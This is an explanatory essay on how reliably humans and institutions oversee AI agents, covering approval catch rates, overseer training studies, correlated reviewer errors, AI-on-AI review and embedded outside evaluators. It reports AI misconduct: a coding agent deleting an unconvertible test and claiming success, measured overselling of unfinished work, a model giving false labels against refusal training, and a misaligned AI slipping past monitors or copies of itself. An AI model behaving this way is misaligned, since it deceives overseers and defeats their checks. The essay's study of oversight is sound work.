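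A high approval rate alone does not show that people review badly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve the other 99.5%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests might have stopped all five dangerous ones or none of them, so judging a reviewer requires knowing what share of the dangerous requests they refused.

Anthropic's trial compared people with the classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode. People reportedly caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents catching more dangerous commands as a benefit of the new default, along with longer stretches of autonomous work.

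A catch rate of 13.6% is very low for people whose approval is supposed to be the safeguard. The exact numbers would change with the definition of a dangerous command and with how closely such commands resembled ordinary ones. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without interruptions. And a classifier that stops a well-meaning agent from deleting the wrong folder might do worse against a misaligned AI that picks commands because they look routine. These are reasons to doubt the 89% as a measure of safety against a hostile system. They cast less doubt on the finding that people catch few dangerous commands, since a person who misses conspicuous dangers is unlikely to do better with disguised ones.

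The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, according to Vonk. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows better than anyone, whereas permission requests come in quick succession and concern technical steps towards a goal the user has already accepted. The rejection rate suggests that people give an AI's proposal more thought when they have a view of their own to compare it with. It doesn't show that they inspect plans for danger, because many of the rejected plans probably just didn't fit what the user had in mind.

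Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have started in auto mode unless the user had set a different default, so many users will never see most of the requests they used to approve.

### More output than anyone can read

The volume of work makes careful approval hard even for people who want to be careful. A typical session in Anthropic's analysis had about four exchanges, and each user instruction led on average to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, or roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words per session.

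By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly oversee a summary of the work, and an AI may have written that summary.

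Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. They write that developers and policymakers tell users to review outputs and check for mistakes but give them almost none of the mechanisms they would need to do so. They add that long use of automated systems weakens the skills overseers rely on. Their position paper reports no new experiment, but the Claude Code figures support its first claim. An "approve" button lets the user stop a dangerous command but gives little help in recognising one.

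### How often the agent's report is false

Overseers who can't read everything depend on the agent's own account of what it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Selena Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, measured how often that account is badly misleading in ordinary work. They analysed about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own staff. They used a language model to check each transcript for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors.

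In one session, the user asked the agent to update a set of tests. The agent could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test. It then reported the tests as converted, with a green tick, so a reader of the summary would have had no reason to look further.

The language model found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions (about 86 of 4,788) and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed signs of malicious intent or had serious consequences, so these rates exclude milder exaggeration. The two groups used different models for different work, and either difference might explain the gap.

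If 1.8% of sessions contain severe overselling, someone who carefully checks 20 of them has about a 70% chance of finding none. At 0.1%, the chance is 98%. An overseer who found none could reasonably conclude that the agent's reports are reliable, and would be right about most of them. The agents in these sessions had no known plan to mislead anyone about a particular decision, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a misaligned AI would lie when it had something to gain.

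### Skilled readers and a silent aid

Automation bias can occur without any assertion from the aid. In another older study recounted by The Transmitter, 50 professional mammography readers interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a breast scan. With the software, the six most skilled readers detected a significantly smaller share of the difficult cancers.

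A likely explanation is that the software also missed many of the difficult cancers, and the readers took an unmarked area as a sign that it was healthy. Six readers are a very small group, and the software was much cruder than today's AI. A better aid would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but readers would also have more reason to trust an unmarked scan. The software's omissions probably affected less skilled readers less, because they would have missed many of those cancers on their own.

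## Whether overseers can be trained to resist

Skill did not protect the best mammography readers from their software's omissions. Besides hiring skilled people, an organisation can warn its overseers about AI errors, let them practise on bad advice, tell them quickly when they were wrong, hold them responsible for the result, and choose people who enjoy thinking hard. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly on students, online volunteers and doctors. Several made people accept less AI advice, good and bad alike, and few made them better at telling the two apart.

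### Caution and discernment

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes appropriate reliance to mean that people can tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They can fail by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, so a fair test of training has to count both. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, measures all four outcomes separately: following right advice, overriding right advice, following wrong advice and overriding wrong advice.

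Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 right and 100 wrong. The table shows one reviewer before training and two ways the training might turn out. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 810 of 900 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 10 points |
| After training, more cautious | 630 of 900 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 points |
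| After training, more discerning | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 50 points |

Both outcomes would count as successes in a trial that measured only how reviewers handled wrong recommendations. But the cautious reviewer rejects 180 more sound recommendations to stop 20 more errors, or nine for each error. That is a good trade if a wrong approval does more than nine times as much harm as a needless refusal, which may well be true of some decisions about dangerous AI systems. The reviewer is still no better at telling which recommendations are wrong, though, and people whose sound work keeps getting rejected will press for a more lenient reviewer.

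### Warnings and courses

The simplest method is to tell people that AI makes mistakes. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this on 36 final-year high school students in Estonia. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its errors. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

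Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the right ones, compared with 19%, which was a statistically significant difference. The text's clearest effect was therefore to make students reject more good advice. The sample was very small. The average student also spent only about four minutes on the text, so a longer course might work better. Oddly, readers of the full text did not report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group did.

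Some earlier warnings worked better, according to the research that Puppart and Aru review. In one study, people relied less heavily on an AI's bad advice after reading a short text about its worse performance on unfamiliar data. In another, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and the rejection of good advice. These warnings may have worked better because the studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. It may also be that people warned about unfamiliar data can tell when to be suspicious, whereas a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes applies equally to every answer. Even a fairly specific warning can fail, as it did for the people whose writing assistant suggested slanted sentences.

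Even after a much longer course, doctors could still be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

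The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points averaged over all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors was probably larger. Every participant had completed 20 hours of AI training, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. It does show that people can still accept errors deliberately placed in an AI's advice after that training.

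Training may also raise people's confidence more than their skill. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. Participants overall did about three points better than a comparison population and overestimated their scores by four. An organisation that asks trained overseers whether they feel able to spot bad advice could get a misleading answer.

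### Practice on bad advice

Practice could work where a lecture fails, because people experience the error themselves. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but the researchers thought such training might not remove complacency completely.

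Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tried something similar with language models. French middle-school students attended a two-hour workshop where they discussed common faults in AI answers and practised revising questions that led to poor answers. Two days later, they and students who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, so the chatbot would probably give a poor reply.

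Students who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the other students. They used complete questions nearly as often as the others, 74.4% compared with 79.2%. When they used an incomplete question, they asked the chatbot a follow-up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct. These are signs of discernment, but the workshop's effect on a standard measure of how well students told the two kinds of question apart was not statistically significant. Their final marks averaged 11.4 out of 20, only slightly above the other students' 10.3.

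The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. Clerc and colleagues also did not retest the students later, and two days is short compared with an overseer's career. There is still little evidence on professionals. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with a diagnosis task using a chatbot, and notes that little research has evaluated the risk of automation bias at that stage of training.

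Ordinary work with a good AI does not seem to provide the same practice. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged false claims much more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. The paper suggests that dependence or fatigue may partly explain the decline. MIT News describes similar research, in which roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at detecting misinformation while their performance fell.

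Other research suggests habits that a course could teach. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people whose AI assistant supplied planted falsehoods. Participants who let fewer falsehoods through tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted, while those who let more through tended to copy whole sections. Some of them hesitated over a falsehood and asked the AI about it, then accepted it anyway. The study can't show whether teaching the better habits would help, because being a careful person may explain both the habits and the better results.

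The hesitation pattern is a warning for overseers who check the AI mainly by questioning it. Walsh reports that after the study in which GPT-4 defended its recommendations harder under pressure, the researchers suggested training staff to recognise persuasion tactics and to check facts outside the chat. Learning to recognise tactics might help against flattery and emotional appeals, but not against a false line in a test report, which contains no tactic to recognise. Checking facts outside the chat would help against both persuasion tactics and false reports.

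### Feedback, payment and accountability

The largest improvement came from telling people immediately whether they were right and paying them when they were. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Some earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right, while the others got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

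When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those with feedback and payment rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. The table compares this result with the two student experiments.

| Method and group | Accepted when good | Accepted when bad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy text: control group | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
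| AI literacy text: readers | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Two-hour workshop: control group | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| Two-hour workshop: attendees | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |
| Feedback and payment: control group | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Feedback and payment: treated group | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The workshop rows concern suggested questions for the chatbot, while the others concern its answers, so the sizes are not directly comparable. The changes in the gap for the text and the workshop could also be due to chance. Only the last pair is strong evidence of discernment.

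Even so, the treated group accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. They answered 64.2% of puzzles correctly when they had to work without AI, but only 45.5% when they had access to a chatbot that was wrong. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that the goal is for people to benefit from AI when it is correct and lose nothing when it isn't. Feedback and payment together only partly achieved this. The experiment also can't show how long the benefit lasts, because the feedback never stopped.

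Shaw and Nave always combined feedback with payment, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Other evidence suggests that each has some effect on its own. In the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment alone made people consult a mistaken AI less and answer somewhat more accurately. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback alone helped people tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one.

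Having to explain oneself can also help. In a 2000 experiment on simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier study of airline pilots by Mosier and colleagues found that those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, though being careful may have been what made them feel accountable. For an overseer, much depends on what the employer measures. Someone whose manager asks mainly why a release is late has a reason to approve quickly, even if their job description includes "accountable for safety".

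### Expertise and the choice of people

Expertise in a subject can help people tell good advice from bad when there is a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

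| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners and did no worse when the suggestions were right, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions overall. But wrong suggestions still cut their accuracy by 37 points on a task they had done for years. The middle group was barely better protected than the beginners, which suggests that moderate experience helps little.

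A smaller study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a stronger effect. Among 20 radiology residents assessing written cases, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high for those at the more advanced of two training levels. The researchers want larger studies to confirm a result that strong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more as outputs become harder to verify. This is a problem for overseers of advanced AI, because its work would be hard for anyone to check.

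Experts can also reject too much of an AI's advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on judgments about tutoring. When the AI was right, the tutors were wrong more often than the online participants in three of the four formats used to present its suggestions. Knowing a subject can make people reluctant to take even good advice about it.

Selecting people for their style of thinking has weaker support. Across the three experiments by Shaw and Nave, people who scored one unit higher on a measure of "need for cognition", the enjoyment of effortful thinking, had about half the odds of adopting a chatbot's wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Scores on a short intelligence test had a similar association, while people who trusted AI more had much higher odds of adopting the wrong answer.

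Part of the benefit may not carry over to oversight. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. Overseers can't avoid the AI's output, because their job is to review it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used another measure of good thinking, actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to consider views other than one's own. People who scored higher on it were less accurate when looking for errors in AI output (odds ratio 0.72). Perhaps open-minded people give the benefit of the doubt even to a mistaken AI.

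Taking more time doesn't necessarily help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones either. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who spent longer on wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right recommendations also rejected more of them.

Testing candidates on a mixture of good and bad AI work would be a safer way to choose overseers than asking about their abilities. In the workshop study, students' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking did not predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they did.

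### The case for professional overseers

An AI company could combine more measures than any of these studies did. It may need only a few dozen people to approve its most dangerous decisions, so it could test hundreds of candidates, pay the best ones well, train them for months on planted failures, and give them time to check. It could also warn them that the AI may be working against them, which hardly any participant in these experiments had reason to believe. If 20 cents a puzzle and immediate feedback can double the rate at which online volunteers reject wrong answers, a programme like this might achieve far more.

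It is reasonable to expect expertise to help overseers catch errors that a specialist can recognise. The findings on experienced radiologists support this, as does Iqbal's study, in which data scientists with more expertise more often scrutinised the agent's output. The expectation is much less convincing for judgment calls. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably predicted which analysts would resist the agent's coin-flip preferences. The trial was small, but a benefit large enough to solve the problem would probably have shown up. The analysts also had no warning that the agent might be taking sides.

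Warning overseers that an AI may be hostile would help, but mostly by making them more cautious. In the earlier example, the manager who had a 20% suspicion of the AI held the model back, but would also have held back every other model with the same report and prior odds, including those that had really passed. To do better, the manager needs a way to tell true reports from false ones, such as knowing which decisions the AI has a stake in or seeing the raw test log.

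The warning may also lose its effect over time. An overseer who reads "this AI may be deceiving you" every morning for a year, and never catches it doing so, will probably start to treat the sentence as a formality. They may know that a clean record does little to prove the AI is honest, but staying suspicious every day takes unusual discipline.

### Where feedback runs out

Feedback is the best-supported way to train overseers to resist, but they would get the least of it where a misaligned AI could do the most harm. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so someone who learned the truth about six of its answers had a 98% chance of seeing at least one error. If an AI lies in one report out of 1,000, an overseer who learns the truth about 100 reports has only about a 10% chance of seeing a lie. The other 90% of overseers would see only truthful reports, which would teach them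 to trust the AI. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this trust would make them easier to mislead, since an AI with a perfect record misled more people when feedback had shown them that record.

With a rare catastrophe, overseers get feedback only after the harm is done. If an AI persuades a company to release a dangerous model, the company may not learn of its error until somebody misuses the model.

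Overseers may get no feedback on judgment calls, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance is harder to detect where people have no clear benchmark for a correct answer. Holding overseers accountable also helps less, because an overseer who was steered toward a defensible choice can honestly justify it.

Planted failures can partly replace natural feedback. A company could slip known errors into an overseer's queue and reveal them soon afterwards, so that a reviewer who would otherwise see one lie in several years sees one every week. This trains reviewers on the kinds of failure the trainers thought of, and a misaligned AI might choose another kind. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the exercises.

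For judgment calls, trainers could have an AI argue for options chosen by coin flip in practice cases, as in the analysts' trial, then show the overseers how often they chose the option it favoured. An analyst who learned that the figure was 86% would have evidence of being steered, even though each choice was defensible. The analysts in the trial mostly gave the agent no credit for their choices, so the figure might surprise them. It is still unknown whether seeing it would change their next decision.

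## Institutional checks, and when they fail together

An organisation that can't make any one overseer hard to mislead can still arrange its checks so that an AI would have to mislead several. The most common arrangement is a second sign-off, where another person must also approve the release. In banks, one employee enters a large payment and another authorises it. This follows the principle of separation of duties, meaning that whoever does a piece of work should not also check it. In the release case, the company had broken that principle before the manager read the report, because the AI agent both ran the safety test and reported the result.

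Other checks involve people with different interests or allow more time for the decision. An outside auditor doesn't lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. An engineer assigned to argue against the release can supply the arguments that a one-sided case leaves out, and a right of appeal lets that engineer take the objection to someone above the manager. A waiting period gives the effect of a persuasive conversation time to fade, but it won't expose a false test result unless someone reruns the test during it.

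How much any of these checks adds depends on whether the second person catches what the first one misses.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of an AI's bad recommendations. If they judge independently, the second misses 30% of those that got past the first, and 9% get past both. But the second reviewer may sometimes just repeat the first one's verdict. Write m for the fraction of bad recommendations that each reviewer misses, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) for the fraction of cases in which the second copies the first. When the first has missed something, the second misses it too with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)m, so

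share missed by both = m × [ρ + (1 − ρ)m] = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Reviewers can also miss the same errors without copying each other, for instance because some errors are hard for everyone to see. The formula still holds if ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when one reviewer's misses don't help to predict the other's and 1 when both miss exactly the same things. If each reviewer misses an error with probability m, this correlation equals the chance that both miss it, minus m², all divided by m(1 − m). Solving for the chance that both miss it gives the same formula.

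If each reviewer misses 30% of cases (m = 0.3), the share that both miss is 9% when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 19.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 30% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

An institution might respond by adding more reviewers. Suppose each of n reviewers misses a fraction m of errors. Suppose also that in a fraction ρ of cases they all rely on one shared source, and so catch or miss the error together, while in the rest they judge independently. The share of errors that gets past all of them is then ρm + (1 − ρ)mⁿ.

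| Correlation of misses | One reviewer | Two | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 13.2% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding reviewers never brings the miss rate below 15%, but two reviewers at a correlation of 0.2 are enough to get below it. A company with two reviewers may therefore gain more by giving them separate evidence than by hiring a third.

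### What a second reader adds in cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is a good setting for measuring the value of a second reviewer, because many missed cancers are found later. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram and a third to settle disagreements, while a single reader is the norm in the United States.

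Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists examined each one without seeing the other's verdict, and the programme called a woman back for tests if either was suspicious. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Another 162 cancers appeared before the women's next screening, roughly two years later.

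If those 162 count as misses, the first reader missed 244 of 860 cancers, or 28%, and both readers missed 19%. Assuming the two were equally good, that implies a correlation of about 0.53 between their misses, close to the middle case in the worked example. If their misses had been independent, the second reader would have caught about 175 of the first reader's 244 misses instead of 82. Some of the later tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time of screening. If half of them were, the correlation would be about 0.36, still well above zero. Both readers could see the opinion of the mammographer who had taken the images, so they did share one source.

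Two other studies make a similar comparison. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covered 28,636 women, and *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* paired eight radiologists in every possible combination. The last column of the table shows the square of a single reader's miss rate.

| Screening data | One reader missed | Two readers missed | Two would miss if independent |
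|---|---|---|---|
| 99,013 Dutch mammograms | 28% | 19% | 8% |
| 28,636 women | 12% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Eight radiologists in pairs | 36% | 31% | 13% |

The second reader caught between about an eighth and somewhat more than half of what the first had missed. This helped in every case, but much less than it would have if the two readers' errors had been independent. The pairs in the last row had to agree before calling a woman back, and one pair, after discussion, dismissed a cancer that the first reader had flagged. It also mattered a good deal who the second reader was, because two specialist breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers.

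In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the second reader found more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Of the additional 612 women called back, 530 turned out not to have cancer, or more than six for every cancer found. A company that lets either of two reviewers block a release should expect fewer bad releases but more needless delays.

Medical figures probably make oversight look more reliable than it is in one respect. A misaligned AI might favour the kinds of falsehood that its reviewers tend to miss together, whereas tumours don't grow where two radiologists are least likely to look. A correlation measured on honest mistakes would then be too low for deliberate deception, which matters most here.

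### Why reviewers miss the same things

A second signer often knows that someone competent has already signed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's verdict with those who couldn't. When the first reader had called a woman back, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the verdict was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible, a drop of about one-seventh. Disagreements usually go to a third reader or a group of readers for arbitration, so fewer of these cases got that further check.

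When the first reader had cleared a woman, seeing that verdict made no measurable difference. This is mildly reassuring, because the worry in AI oversight is deference to an all-clear. But the comparison was not randomised, and the first readers' decisions also differed slightly between the two groups, even though there was no earlier verdict for them to see. An earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues review found a larger effect on missed cancers. Screening there detected 83% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first verdict and 76% when they could, though blind reading also led to more biopsies on healthy women. Both programmes paired professional peers, whereas in a company the first signer may be the second signer's boss.

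Having a partner can also make people check less. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier experiments on this. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In simulated chemical plants, people verified fewer of an automated system's decisions when they worked in pairs, and in one of these studies the pair together verified no more than a single person.

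Sharing responsibility weakens the second sign-off in a different way, by raising m. Suppose it raises each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 40%. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 28%, almost as much as the 30% missed by one reviewer who knew that nobody else would look. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that the radiologists in their own study might have read differently without a second reader.

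With AI agents, the most important shared source may be the agent's own summary. If the agent leaves a crashed test out of a morning report that the manager, the safety lead and an executive all read, all three will miss it, however carefully they read. Their errors on that question are perfectly correlated, even if they have never discussed it and have no wish to please one another. To catch the omission, one of them needs to open the test log.

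Reviewers who consult separate copies of the same model have a similar problem. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs when left to itself. Two analysts who each ask it for a second opinion will therefore often agree, and their manager may take the agreement as confirmation.

### AI systems that check one another

People can't read all of the output, so companies also use AI to review AI. This can work well against ordinary mistakes. In Anthropic's comparison of people with the classifier in Claude Code, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. One skilled reviewer can catch far more than two poor ones, even if the poor reviewers' misses are fully independent. Two people who each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands would together miss about 75%, while the classifier alone missed 11%. Adding an independent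 person to the classifier would reduce that only to about 9.5%.

Two copies of one model may make different mistakes on ordinary work, so one may catch the other's. But if training has given the model an aim its developers didn't intend, both copies have that aim, and the reviewing copy has a reason to pass the deliberately deceptive work that most needs stopping. Its catch rate on routine errors would not reveal this.

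The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues came close to testing whether checks fail together. When honest labels would have helped to train refusals out of later models, judge models from other companies gave false labels far less often than Claude Mythos Preview did. This is a reason to check a model's work with a model from a different family. However, models from different companies still learn from much of the same text and may share some blind spots.

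Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the report's assessment of the risk that the company's models are misaligned. Claude might well find a gap in the reasoning or an incorrect figure. But if the assessment had wrongly concluded that Claude was safe, Claude's agreement would provide very little reassurance, though an objection from it would be worth taking seriously.

### Human advisers are misaligned too

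The commenter who wanted to rename Rushing's problem "temptation to defer" was optimistic because institutions have long dealt with advisers who don't share their aims. Human technical advisers are often quite misaligned with the politicians they advise. Specialists tend to play up the threats their own field studies, and some have political biases. These advisers have a good deal of influence, and politicians sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little, but this has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause problems of about the same size, and asked what catastrophic belief an AI could instil that a human adviser could not.

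The argument is strong because it relies on a long record of real institutions, whereas most evidence on AI persuasion comes from sessions of an hour or less. The correlation formula may explain why the record has been so good. A general who exaggerates the military threat competes for money with a health official who exaggerates the risk of an epidemic, and each has staff who can find flaws in the other's case. Their errors point in different directions, so a minister who understands neither subject can still learn something from watching them argue.

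Survival is a low standard, though. A government can outlast a terrible decision it made on bad advice, and a company can outlast the release of a model that hurts many people.

The commenter held the view with low confidence and named two circumstances in which it would fail. In the first, decision-makers can no longer understand the matter, even with opposing advisers to help them. A manager who can't follow either side of a dispute about a training method has to pick whom to believe, and will probably pick the side with the better record. In the second, the simple default action becomes catastrophic. At present, a confused leader can usually refuse or wait, and a manager in doubt can hold a model back at the cost of some revenue. If waiting were disastrous, say because only the AI could stop an ongoing attack in time, the leader would have to act on advice they couldn't assess.

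Rushing replied that AI will also shape what everyone else in the building sees. A human adviser has trouble influencing many other decision-makers at once, and the person being advised still does most of the thinking about whether the claims are true, what the adviser stands to gain, and what opponents say. Rushing expects AI to be both assistant and adviser, summarising the documents and conversations people would use to form a second opinion. The general and the health official would then both be working from briefings by the same model, which would raise ρ in the formula without anyone deciding to raise it.

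The commenter and Rushing disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter mostly had somewhat weaker AIs in mind, and agreed that the temptation to defer to Rushing's stronger AIs on every question of strategy would probably be large. They disagreed more about a further safeguard. The commenter suspected that developers would not simply let their models answer freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. Rushing was unsure that developers would succeed in controlling those answers, and also worried about many decisions that are each harmless but catastrophic together.

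Advisers and officials still have plenty of information that no AI has written or filtered. How long the optimistic argument holds depends largely on whether institutions keep such information available.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, two leading AI developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, an evaluator that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

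According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise. It can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

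Two METR reviews of the same August risk report show the importance of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report itself, under older terms that also let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions. A reviewer with only the report can find a weak argument in it but can't find a test it doesn't mention. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also saw extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such a disagreement is some evidence that METR and Anthropic don't always miss the same problems.

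In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. The redactions did not stop METR from noticing a problem, but they prevented anyone else from checking its reading of the missing evidence, so the public has to rely on a single independent reviewer on those points.

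OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for hidden misbehaviour) and Goodfire (which studies models' internal workings). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether training rewards models for subverting controls and whether anyone would notice if they did. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

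OpenAI keeps more control over what the assessors see and publish than the word "embedded" suggests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that exist only inside the company. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

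Apollo's terms allow confidential information to be redacted, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in its published reports only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication is sensible when the problem is a security hole, but less so when the model goes on sale in the meantime.

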